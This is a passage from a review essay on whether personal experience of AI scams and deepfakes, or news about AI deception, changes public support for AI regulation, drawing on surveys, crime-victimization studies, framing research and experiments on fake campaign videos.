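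Even the 0.04 is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from almost zero to 0.08. It rests on one of the table's eight links from contact to risk, only two of which were statistically significant. The other significant link was between frequency and perceived risk to oneself. If there were no real relationships, eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

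The same calculation gives a much larger indirect effect for the belief that deepfakes influence other people: about 0.21, three times the belief's direct coefficient of 0.07. People who held that belief more strongly also perceived more risk to the media (0.31), the economy (0.37) and themselves (0.16). Part of this is nearly true by definition, since someone who thinks deepfakes sway the public will naturally call them a risk. Still, controlling for perceived risk in this survey did hide an effect of this belief, though not an effect of having met a deepfake.

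Mediation analysis assumes that experience comes before worry and worry before support, and a single survey cannot confirm that order, however much data it collects. People who are already worried about deepfakes may look out for them, notice more of them and report more contact. In that case, worry affects both reported contact and support, and the researchers were right to hold it constant. The model also adjusts for other beliefs that an encounter might change, such as how widespread deepfakes are and how much they influence others, so the table may omit some indirect effects.

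### Other surveys of AI attitudes

Larger and more recent surveys confirm that people who see more risk in AI are more supportive of regulating it, but they leave out experience of fraud. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. Agreement was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk to society and among those who knew more about AI. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference. The analysis did not include experience of scams or deepfakes as a predictor.

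Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether people expected AI to affect them personally for better or worse. Respondents also chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals with randomly varied features, such as whether the aim was to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation. Protection beat innovation by 12 percentage points overall, and by more among people who expected AI to affect them badly. The paper's conclusion describes preferences as shaped by "perceived risk and personal exposure", but the survey question measured an expectation about the future. Someone may expect to lose a job to AI without ever having met an AI scam, and someone who has lost money to one may still expect AI to be good for them in other ways. The randomisation can't show how meeting a scam affects support for regulation, because it applied to the proposals and not to people's experiences.

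*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023 to see whether trust and perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI technologies. The researchers controlled for "exposure", which they measured as how often people came into contact with AI systems and with news or stories about AI. Someone who chats with a customer service bot every day would count as highly exposed, even if they had never met an AI scam.

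*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), another American survey, covers fraud as a worry rather than as an experience. One of its eight questions about concerns dealt with AI-generated calls or messages that manipulate people into revealing their social security or credit card numbers. The answers can show who is afraid of such calls, but not whether people who have received them think differently about AI.

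One extra question in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey could have filled this gap. In Gallup's survey, about 1.2% of American adults lived in a household that believed it had lost money to an AI scam in the past year. If the rate were the same in all seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg's sample would include about 170 such people. If these people's answers varied about as much as answers did in Switzerland, the survey could have estimated their average support to within roughly 0.2 points on the seven-point scale.

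### News of cyberattacks

Researchers know more about cyberattacks, which they have been able to study with experiments. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,022 Israelis to see simulated news reports, some about deadly cyberattacks and others about nonlethal ones. Those who saw reports of attacks became more supportive of strict cybersecurity rules, which the researchers attributed to a greater sense of threat. Reports of deadly attacks increased support for making the government warn citizens, while reports of nonlethal attacks increased support for oversight.

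The experiment is evidence that an event can make people feel threatened and that this feeling can lead them to support rules, which the Swiss survey could not establish. Because the researchers assigned the reports at random, earlier worries cannot explain the result. The participants had only watched the news and had lost nothing themselves, which suggests that people need not be victims to respond this way. It also makes the experiment a better guide to the effects of media exposure than to those of being cheated.

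There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect from AI scams. An attack on a country's infrastructure is a matter of national security, so people expect the government to respond. The rules in the experiment also dealt directly with cyberattacks, whereas a person who hears about a cloned voice has to connect the crime to the developer of the software. Israel is also an unusual place for such a study. According to *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance*, which describes a virtual-reality experiment, people in a long conflict tend to see even unrelated events as signs of danger.

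Cyberattacks could also weaken support for regulation by reducing trust in government. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Shandler, Dor and Canetti, 2022), a summary of research for a general audience, describes this loss of trust as one consequence of attacks. In the Swiss survey, people who trusted institutions less also supported regulation less. If widespread scams convince people that the state cannot protect them, some may conclude that new laws would be useless.

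### Why a personal loss may matter less than expected

News about strangers could move opinion even though personal contact with deepfakes apparently does not, a pattern political scientists have seen before. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed decades of research in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991) and concluded that people's material interests usually have little effect on their political opinions. General values and views about what is good for the country tend to matter more. The main exceptions are policies with large and obvious consequences for the person.

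The Swiss results fit this well. With all measures on a common scale, perceived risk to the media (0.27) and the economy (0.25) predicted support about three times as strongly as perceived risk to oneself (0.08). In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, too, it was perceived risk to society that predicted support.

A law on AI will not bring back money a victim has already lost, so an AI scam may not be one of the exceptions, even though the loss can be very large. A victim has a much more obvious interest in a rule that makes banks refund the money. Self-interest could therefore make victims noticeably keener on refunds while barely affecting their views on AI labels or safety tests. A survey that asked only about AI regulation would miss that difference.

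### What crime does to its victims' politics

Studies of crime have an advantage over the experiments because their subjects are real victims. *Crime Victimization and Political Participation* (Bateson, 2012) analyzed surveys from five continents and found that people who said they had recently been victims of crime participated more in politics than comparable people who had not. For example, they were up to 8 percentage points more likely to protest or to attend political and town meetings. Bateson compares the effect to that of five to ten additional years of education. Victims of nonviolent crime also participated more.

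The evidence on which policies victims want is much less clear than the evidence on whether they take part in politics. Bateson's earlier paper, *The Political Consequences of Crime Victimization in Latin America*, found that victims were less satisfied with the police and more concerned about crime as a public issue. They were also more in favour of harsh policing and vigilantism in some surveys but not in others. If this carries over to AI scams, victims may become more politically active and more worried about fraud without agreeing on a remedy. The remedies that crime victims sometimes favour are aimed at criminals, and nothing in these results suggests that victims turn against the makers of the tools criminals use.

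A small change in victims' political activity could still affect AI regulation in a way that opinion surveys can't measure. Legislators hear from people who write to them and attend meetings, so a few hundred angry victims may have more influence than a shift of a few points in a poll.

However, Bateson's surveys, like almost all the evidence in this field, compare victims with other people at a single point in time, and the two groups may have differed before the crime. Outgoing and opinionated people, for example, may be more willing both to tell an interviewer about a crime and to go to a political meeting.

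Sønderskov, Dinesen and colleagues (2020), in *Crime Victimization Increases Turnout*, avoided this problem by using official Danish records. The records showed whether each eligible voter in 44 municipalities had voted in the 2009 and 2013 local elections, and whether they had reported a crime to the police. Turnout rose by about 6 percentage points between the two elections, and the researchers checked whether it rose more among people who became victims in between. This comparison cancels out any stable difference between victims and others, such as personality.

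Turnout rose by 2.9 percentage points more among victims of violent crime than among people who had not been victims. The difference was still 1.9 points in a stricter comparison with people who became victims of violent crime shortly after the 2013 election. These later victims presumably resembled the earlier ones in most ways, but the crime could not yet have affected their vote.

For non-violent crime, which included fraud, the effect was close to zero (−0.2 points, not statistically significant). This is the most direct evidence on how fraud affects its victims' politics, and it counts against the idea that AI scams change much. But the category also includes pickpocketing, which may hide a stronger effect of serious fraud. A parent who has heard a perfect copy of their child's voice begging for help may have had an experience closer to a violent crime. The records also cover only reported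 crimes, and they contain votes rather than opinions.

Across the two elections in the Danish study, victims of violent crime were about 7 percentage points less likely to vote than other people, even after the usual statistical adjustments. A researcher with an ordinary survey would have concluded that violence keeps people from voting, when in fact it made them more likely to vote. Scam victims may also have differed from other people before they were scammed. They may spend more time online, take more financial risks or be more trusting, and any of these could go with particular views on AI. So even if a survey found that victims of AI scams want stricter or weaker rules, being scammed could have the opposite effect.

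Comparing victims with everyone else also misses the effect of fear on people who haven't been victims. *Fear and Political Participation*, a study of African data, estimates that fear of crime accounts for 10% to 23% of the effect on participation that earlier researchers attributed to being a victim. Far more people fear AI scams than have lost money to one, so fear could have a larger total effect on public opinion than losing money does, even if its effect on each person is much smaller.

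Nobody appears to have followed victims of fraud or data breaches over time and asked which rules they want on technology. Data breaches would be an imperfect comparison because their victims usually get a letter from the company that lost their data and know whom to blame, while victims of a cloned voice rarely learn whose software made it. The Danish design would suit AI scams better. A researcher with access to a bank's or police force's fraud reports could run one survey and compare people cheated in the six months before it with people cheated in the six months after. The later victims would have answered before the scam could change their opinions.

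## Experiments: what changes when people see or read about AI deception

Surveys cannot rule out that scam victims differed from other people before they were scammed. Experiments solve this problem by randomly assigning people to groups, which makes the groups roughly alike at the start, even in ways nobody measured.

Researchers cannot defraud people at random, but they could give an effective scam blocker to a random half of a large group and ask everyone about AI rules a year later. But losses are rare. In Gallup's survey, 6% of American adults had lost money to a scam in the past year. If the blocker halved that to 3%, and losing money made a victim 10 percentage points more likely to support some rule, support in the two groups would differ by only 0.3 points (3% of 10). Detecting that gap would take more than half a million participants. Existing experiments therefore randomise what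 people read or watch, and no participant loses money.

### Reading about fake campaign videos

The most relevant experiments are about elections. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three American studies from 2024 with more than 7,600 respondents in total. The researchers registered their predictions and methods before running each study.

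The research began with an ordinary survey of 1,199 people, who read about a random selection of fifteen ways in which campaigns use AI. Fake social media posts by invented supporters worried 76% of those who read about them, and deepfakes that attack an opponent worried 72%. But half also worried about AI that plans which doors volunteers should knock on. Many Americans seem to dislike any use of AI in politics, especially deceptive uses.

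The second study tested whether learning about deception changes what people want. In June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues recruited 1,985 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and split them at random into four groups of about 500. One group read that candidates from all parties use AI to make videos of opponents saying or doing things they never said or did. A second group read about AI that writes campaign emails and speeches, and a third read about AI that tailors messages to individual voters. The control group read nothing.

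Everyone then said whether they agreed that work on powerful AI systems, and their use, should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In the control group 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who had read about the fake videos.

The margin of error for this 9-point difference depends on the uncertainty in both percentages. With 497 people in each group, it is

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 497 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 497) ≈ 0.058

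or about 6 percentage points. The effect is therefore probably somewhere between 3 and 15 points. Zero is very unlikely, but the experiment cannot distinguish a slight shift in opinion from a large one.

Some of the 9 points may come from thinking about AI in politics, which the control group had no reason to do. The other two texts help to check this. Compared with people who read about fake videos, support for a halt was about 6 points lower among those who read about emails and speeches and about 7 points lower among those who read about tailored messages. Only the 7-point gap was statistically significant, though the two gaps are nearly the same size. Deception itself probably accounts for most of the effect.

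The researchers also asked about other kinds of regulation. The figures below come from the appendix to an earlier version of the paper (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025).

| Measure | Control group | Read about fake videos | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt to powerful AI (share who agree) | 29% | 38% | 9 points (3 to 15) |
| Stricter oversight of AI in elections (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 5.51 | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.82) |
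| Priority in AI regulation (1 = safety, 7 = innovation) | 3.31 | 3.08 | −0.23 (−0.43 to −0.02) |
| Stricter regulation of AI in general (1 to 7) | 3.53 | 3.73 | 0.20 (−0.01 to 0.41) |

Support rose most for rules on the subject people had just read about. Support for oversight of AI in elections rose by a third of a standard deviation, compared with about an eighth for regulation of AI in general. If news of fraud has a similar effect, it may raise support for rules against fraud more than for rules on AI.

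The general scale in the last row of the table complicates the headline result because it did not change significantly (p = .058), even though one of the three statements it averages calls for almost exactly the same halt. The text may have persuaded people who were already close to agreeing, which a yes-or-no question detects better than an average of ratings. Chance may also have contributed, since testing several measures raises the odds of a false positive. A common precaution is to divide the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives .0125 for these four. The results for the halt (p = .002) and for election oversight pass this stricter test, but the shift toward safety (p = .031) does not.

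The experiment may, however, understate the effect of news about deception. Only 75% of the people who read about fake videos could afterwards pick out what the text had described, although most of the others chose a vaguer answer that was not entirely wrong. The control group had also surely heard of deepfakes before, so the 9-point difference shows only what one more short text added to earlier coverage. Jungherr and colleagues found that 64% of 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections discussed deceptive uses.

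### When readers learn which party did it

In the third study, later the same month, Jungherr and colleagues told some participants which party was responsible for the deception. They recruited 4,451 people in separate samples of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A third of each sample read that Democratic candidates were making fake videos of their opponents, a third read the same about Republican candidates, and a third, the control group, read nothing. The table shows support for a halt in each control group and how many percentage points higher it was among those who read about the fake videos, with 95% intervals.

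| | Control group | Text blamed Republicans | Text blamed Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 28% | +12 (6 to 18) | +7 (1 to 12) |
| Independents | 34% | +4 (−1 to 10) | +3 (−3 to 9) |
| Republicans | 39% | 0 (−6 to 6) | +5 (−1 to 11) |

Support for a halt rose significantly only among Democrats, and it rose even when they read about deception by their own party. Democrats had also started with the lowest support. After reading about Republican deception, they supported a halt about as much as Republicans who had read nothing.

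The third study confirms that reading about AI deception raises support for a halt, though by rather less than the second study suggested. Five of the six estimates are positive, and their average is a rise of about 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8. The average rise was 7 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the margin of error for that gap is also about 7 points. It is therefore uncertain how much the effect depends on party, and the results don't justify concluding that only Democrats respond.

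Democrats became more worried about AI in campaigns whichever party was accused, but Republicans did so only when the Democrats were accused. No group rated the accused party significantly lower than the control group did. Jungherr and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, not just too small to detect, and ruled out any drop in ratings larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

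The only significant change in party ratings was that Republicans who read about deception by Republicans rated the Democratic Party, not their own, 0.19 points lower on a seven-point scale. They also moved 0.27 points toward putting innovation before safety, according to the appendix's description of the scale. The researchers had predicted a move toward safety, but their summary counts this result as supporting their prediction, apparently by mistake.

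### Did trust fall, and is a halt an overreaction?

Jungherr and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim that AI deception "erodes public trust". In the second study, people who read about fake videos rated elections about as fair as the control group did (0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.28 lower to 0.08 higher). In the third study, perceived fairness fell significantly in two of six comparisons: by 0.21 points among Democrats who read about Republican deception, and by 0.23 points among independents who read about Democratic deception. The average fall across all six was about 0.1 points. Elsewhere in the article, the researchers write that they saw no immediate decline in perceived fairness, which is hard to reconcile with the two significant declines or with their claim about trust.

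The studies provide better evidence on personal control. In the second study, people who had read about the fake videos agreed more strongly, by 0.28 points, that AI makes it harder to make informed decisions and control one's life. None of the three studies measured trust in AI companies, so they cannot show whether deception increases support for rules by reducing that trust.

The researchers also treat the extra support for a halt as a problem. In the earlier version, they warned of "overly restrictive AI policies". In the journal version, which is milder, they describe the shift in opinion as symbolic pressure on policymakers and point out that strong public concern about guns has not produced much American legislation. In both versions, they warn that sweeping bans could slow innovation without reducing risk much.

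The experiments don't measure that cost, and support for a halt may be a reasonable response to a real threat. Jungherr and colleagues partly concede this when they call a preference for safety "rational considering perceived threats". Someone who has just learned that candidates of every party fake videos, and who will vote for one of them anyway, can't do much about it by voting, so restricting the tool may look like the only remedy left. The question also asked about a halt only "for the time being", so people who agreed may want AI development to resume under better rules.

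Still, a halt to all powerful AI is a very broad response to fake campaign videos. It would also stop medical and scientific uses, and saying yes to it in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Respondents could also back much narrower rules for elections, and readers' views shifted most on those. Even after reading about the fake videos, 62% did not support a halt.

### Watching a deepfake

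In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect people, which they found in a search in April 2024. Their list of what each study measured does not include support for AI rules. Most of the researchers examined whether viewers believe a deepfake, share it, remember events that never happened or think worse of the person it shows.

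Ching and colleagues cite an early experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, as evidence that deepfakes make people trust news and social media less. Lu and Chu measured views on policy. They showed participants deepfakes of people who had supposedly died, campaigning on an issue connected with their death. Participants found these "digital resurrections" disrespectful and became less supportive of the cause. Disapproval of how somebody uses AI can therefore affect people's views on a policy, though the policy in this experiment had nothing to do with AI.

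It is less clear that video affects people more than text does. Six of the 22 studies compared the two. Participants found deepfakes more credible than text in two studies but not in two others, and in the remaining two, deepfakes were no better than text at creating false memories. *Deepfakes Fool Voters*, a summary of two experiments with 5,750 Americans, reports that deepfakes deceived people no more than headlines or audio did. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a similar comparison using fake stories about Irish politicians, in which video may have had no advantage over text.

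If the format makes so little difference, the short written texts that Jungherr and colleagues used may be a fair substitute for a television report. The comparison is imperfect, though, because researchers in the studies of video and text tried to deceive participants with false stories, while the people who read about fake campaign videos knew from the start that the videos were fake.

A small undergraduate thesis, *Deepfakes and the Erosion of U.S. Democracy* (Ringdahl, 2025), combined a deepfake with questions about regulation. Its 104 participants, mostly students in California, each chose the word "Hotdog" or "Hamburger". Those who chose "Hotdog" watched two real clips of Barack Obama, and the others watched one real clip and one deepfake. The assignment was not truly random because participants chose the word themselves, although that choice probably has little to do with views on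 AI.

Participants as a whole strongly agreed that technologies like deepfakes need stronger regulation, with an average of 4.41 out of 5. Ringdahl does not report whether people who saw the deepfake wanted more regulation than those who did not, although the study's design allows that comparison. An average so close to the maximum also left little room for a difference.

Ringdahl did find that viewers who thought the deepfake more realistic were somewhat more likely to report losing trust in political figures (r = .25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But viewers were not randomly assigned to find it realistic, so this correlation, like one from an ordinary survey, can't show that the realism caused the loss of trust. People who already distrusted politicians may have found it easier to believe that a video of Obama swearing was real.

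In the control group, which had watched only real clips, 69% of participants named one when asked which of the two was the deepfake. Most accepted the question's implication that one clip was fake. Researchers studying deepfakes can therefore easily make participants suspicious of real recordings, and anyone measuring trust afterwards must account for this.

### Minutes, days and months

None of the 22 studies in the review followed participants beyond the session in which they saw the deepfake. Jungherr and colleagues also asked their questions in the same survey that presented the text, and they acknowledge that a single short description cannot show the effects of repeated exposure over time. This research therefore doesn't establish whether the effects last, and a brief effect would matter little for AI policy.

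In a more recent experiment, Michael Hameleers and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021 (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). Some participants watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. The American deepfake made it sound as if Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

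Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks made them believe the videos even less but didn't restore their opinions of the politicians. Those opinions had largely recovered on their own by the end of the week.

If support for AI rules fades as quickly, most of the 9 points would be gone within days. It might last longer, because Americans had known Pelosi for years and could return to their earlier opinion of her, while most people have thought much less about a halt to AI and may have no settled opinion to return to. But if one paragraph can change their opinion, the next thing they read could change it back.

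In real life, people read about AI deception more than once. Americans who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought even less of her than those who saw it once, so repetition may sustain or strengthen an effect. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking the same people the same question about AI a month later.

In the week-long experiment, people also changed their minds about the politician but not about the issue. Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake did not become more sympathetic to the riot. By contrast, in the experiments on campaign deception, ratings of the accused parties held steady while support for a halt to AI rose. The difference may be because a deepfake directs attention to the person it imitates, while a text about deepfakes directs attention to the technology. If so, hearing about AI scams could affect views on AI more than receiving a scam call does, especially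 when the recipient never learns that AI was involved.

### From fake politicians to stolen money

One reason not to apply these results directly to fraud is that readers in the experiments knew AI had made the fake videos, because the text was about little else. Scam victims often cannot tell whether AI played any part, so a real scam may not affect their opinions about AI. The experiments show only what can happen once a person is sure that AI was involved.

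Scams also differ from election deception in who is responsible. Readers in the election experiments turned against the technology but not against the politicians who misused it, perhaps because many Americans are loyal to a party. Fraudsters have no such loyalty to protect them, so people who hear about a cloned voice can blame the criminal alone and may see no need to restrict AI. Or, since the criminal is usually anonymous and often abroad, they may decide that governments can only act against the technology. The election experiments cannot show which reaction is more common.

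Losing money also brings things like shame, quarrels with the bank and months of worry about bills, which a paragraph cannot reproduce. These could make a victim's reaction much stronger than a reader's, or direct it instead toward the bank that refused a refund or the victim's own carelessness. So the effect of being cheated could be smaller than the 9 points, even though being cheated is far more serious than reading about it.

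Experiments could resemble real fraud more closely without harming anyone. Researchers have already played simulated scam calls to participants, for instance in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, to test whether they recognise AI voices. A similar experiment could randomly assign people to three groups. Two groups would hear the same recording, but one would be told that the voice was an AI clone and the other that it belonged to a human impostor. The third group would hear an unrelated call. If the clone group wanted stricter AI rules than the impostor group, the difference would be due to the belief that AI was involved, not to the fraud itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 30% to 35%, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 4,200 in total, slightly fewer than Jungherr and colleagues recruited for their third study.

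Researchers could even randomise who gets a simulated scam attempt. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails as training, and a researcher could survey the staff about AI some weeks later. Simulated calls in the cloned voice of an employee's child would be much harder to justify. Because none of these employees would lose anything, researchers would still have to follow real victims over time to measure the effect of an actual loss.

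## News coverage, political leaders and how the problem is presented

News coverage may shape opinion on AI rules more than fraud itself does, because it reaches more people. About 1.2% of American adults live in a household that believes it lost money to an AI scam in the past year. Even if such a loss raised support for some rule by 30 percentage points, an enormous effect, support in the whole population would rise by less than 0.4 points. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) found in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* that 77% of the Americans they surveyed came across news about AI at least weekly. If that news raised their support by 5 points, about the average effect in the larger experiment on fake campaign videos, support in the population would rise by almost 4 points. Even if nine-tenths of that effect faded, coverage would still raise support about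 as much as the losses.

The comparison is crude because most AI news isn't about fraud. It also treats all coverage the same, although two accurate reports of the same crime can lead readers to blame different people.

### One victim or a trend

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic television news reports, which tell the story of a particular person or event, from thematic reports, which cover trends, causes and policies. He showed people different versions of the news and asked who was responsible for the problem. After episodic reports about a poor person or family, viewers tended to hold poor people themselves responsible for poverty. After thematic reports, they more often pointed to society and the government. The pattern did not hold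 for every issue, as viewers blamed unemployment on the economy and the government whichever version they saw.

An episodic story about voice cloning might describe a retired teacher who hears a clone of her grandson's voice say he has crashed a car, withdraws $9,000 and hands it to a courier. A thematic story might start with the FBI's count of AI-related complaints, then cover whether companies that sell cloning tools check that the speaker has agreed. If Iyengar's finding applies here, readers of the episodic story will think about the thief, or about why the teacher didn't call her grandson back, while readers of the thematic story are more likely to think about developers and lawmakers.

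Iyengar's finding may not carry over to AI scams, though. The headline on the teacher's story will probably mention AI, so even an episodic report names a cause beyond the people involved. A reader may also identify with the teacher more easily than Iyengar's viewers identified with a family on welfare.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence. The thematic text about fake campaign videos, which described what candidates of all parties do without telling any individual's story, raised support for a halt to powerful AI. But Israelis who saw simulated news reports of attacks, which are closer to episodic coverage, became more supportive of strict cybersecurity rules. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning readers to one of the two versions of the teacher's story, then asking whom they blame and which rules they want.

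### Television news and worry about AI

In August 2023, Yan and colleagues surveyed a quota sample of 1,000 US adults about both news and first-hand use of AI. When asked how concerned they were that AI could spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election, 38.8% said they were somewhat concerned and 44.6% said they were very concerned.

Yan and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. If 80% of a group is concerned, the odds are 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise them to 6 to 1, or 86%. Respondents rated how often they followed AI news on a seven-step scale from "never" to "several times an hour", and each step up was associated with 1.28 times the odds of concern (95% interval 1.13 to 1.46). Respondents who had used a tool such as ChatGPT had almost the same odds of concern as those who had not (odds ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.86 to 1.28).

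Among seven sources of AI news, only television had a statistically significant link with concern. The odds of being concerned were 1.47 times as high for people who got AI news from television (confidence interval 1.03 to 2.11), which is equivalent to the share of concerned people rising from 80% to about 85%. The link was much stronger among people aged 65 and over, at roughly four times the odds (coefficient 1.38), but that estimate is unreliable because the sample had too few older people.

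Yan and colleagues have decent evidence that people who follow AI news are more worried, but little evidence that television is linked to more worry than newspapers. The coefficient for print was 0.36, almost identical to television's 0.38, though less certain.

Part of the link between following AI news and concern about AI may reflect awareness of AI rather than worry about it. The researchers counted "don't know" answers as unconcerned, and these made up 7.1 of the 16.6 percentage points in that category. People who follow AI news are presumably less likely to answer "don't know", so they would look more concerned even if the news had not worried them. Worried people may also seek out more news about AI.

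The survey's most important limit for understanding AI scams is that using ChatGPT is very different from being cheated by a cloned voice. The survey suggests that news matters more than experience with AI tools, but it doesn't show whether news matters more than experience with fraud. This finding also concerns worry about elections. The questionnaire covered AI regulation too, but the article does not relate those answers to news use.

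### Alarming and balanced warnings

*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) tested whether the tone of a warning changes what people want. The experiment, run in May 2022, randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to three groups. One group read an article that stressed the dangers of online disinformation. Another read a balanced article that cited the same studies but added evidence that disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects. The control group read nothing.

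The researchers then measured support for restrictions, using statements that mentioned a drawback. One was that the government should restrict false information online "even if it limits people from freely publishing or accessing information". The table shows how far each group differed from the control group on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals.

| | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
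| Perceived threat of disinformation | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Support for restrictions | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |

The alarmist article raised support for restrictions by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect such effects to build up, because people read many warnings over the years. They also note that the control group already rated the threat at 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for the rating to rise.

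More surprisingly, the balanced article made people much less worried without making them any less supportive of restrictions. In the control group, people who saw a greater threat wanted more restrictions (r = .37). Given the spread of the answers, that correlation means each extra point of perceived threat went with about 0.47 points more support. If worry caused support at that rate, the 0.81-point fall in worry should have lowered support by about 0.38 points. The interval for the article's effect on support rules out a fall that large.

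In the Swiss deepfake survey and others like it, perceived risk is the best predictor of support for rules, but this result suggests that changing how much risk people perceive may not change their support. Perhaps the balanced article reassured readers about the size of the problem while reminding them that it existed. The alarmist article's effect could also be due to chance, since its p-value was .04 and the 0.17-point gap between the two articles is within the margin of error.

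Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call public support for restrictions that limit free expression "troubling". Their worry applies less to rules against fraud. They consider alarm about disinformation exaggerated because studies find that false information has limited reach. Fraud victims, however, have lost money, although nobody knows how much of it was stolen using AI. A rule against false information would also restrict much more legitimate speech than a rule against cloning people's voices without permission.

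### The word "deepfake"

A single word can frame an issue. "Deepfake" contains the word "fake", and Vogler and colleagues note that public discussion in Switzerland often associates the term with disinformation, pornography and crime. Film studios and software companies may prefer "synthetic media", which can describe the same technology without implying deception.

In *Deepfakes or synthetic media?*, Rauchfleisch, Vogler and de Seta (2025) investigated how this choice of label affects the risks and benefits people see in the technology. A change in these perceptions may in turn change support for regulation. In the Swiss data, each additional point of perceived risk to the media was associated with 0.33 points more support. If that link were causal, a label that lowered this perceived risk by half a point would lower support by about 0.17 points. The balanced article on disinformation suggests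 that the real change could be even smaller.

Pollsters face the same choice of words. A question about banning "deepfakes" could produce a different majority from one about banning "synthetic media", even if both covered the same videos.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out fraud?

Much of the news about AI is about whether it could one day escape human control. Critics say these stories distract the public from current harms. If they are right, such coverage could reduce public interest in rules against scams.

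In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. There were 7,800 participants in the first and third experiments and 3,000 in the second. All were American except 1,500 British participants in the second. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

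The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

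One result did fit the critics' view. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of significance after the correction (p = .051), and in the larger third experiment it was 0.11 points in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual .05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

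Among immediate harms, participants were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Results for fraud would probably be similar, but the experiments don't show this. They also provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders could still neglect present harms even if the public does not.

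Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups and want stricter AI rules, argue from similar evidence that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people. They say concern rises more when messages are about harms closer to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Scams that use a cloned voice to ask for money are a clear example of such a harm.

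### How a scare can feed itself

A few cases can produce a lot of worry if coverage and politics reinforce each other. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this process as an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Applied to AI scams, the cascade would run as follows:

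1. A vivid case becomes public, such as the fake video call at Arup.

2. Journalists, friends and companies repeat it. A case that people have heard of ten times comes to mind as easily as ten cases.

3. People come to see the risk as higher, partly because everyone around them seems worried. Those with doubts may keep quiet, since playing down a fraud can look like indifference to its victims.

4. Politicians respond with hearings and bills. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists or businesses that promote a risk for their own purposes. A company that sells software to block scam calls has an obvious reason to do so.

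5. The hearings and bills are news themselves, so coverage grows, and the fact that politicians are acting seems to confirm that the danger is serious.

Whether this loop keeps going depends on how much new coverage each round produces. Suppose every 100 stories lead, through public worry and political reactions, to 60 more. Those 60 lead to 36, and so on, until coverage dies down at a total of 100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250 stories. If every 100 stories led to 100 or more, the total would keep growing until the public lost interest or something else filled the news.

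Until recently, political parties seem not to have responded to public concern about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. Yet in their late 2024 survey in the United States, Germany and Italy, 64% of the control group wanted politicians to intervene.

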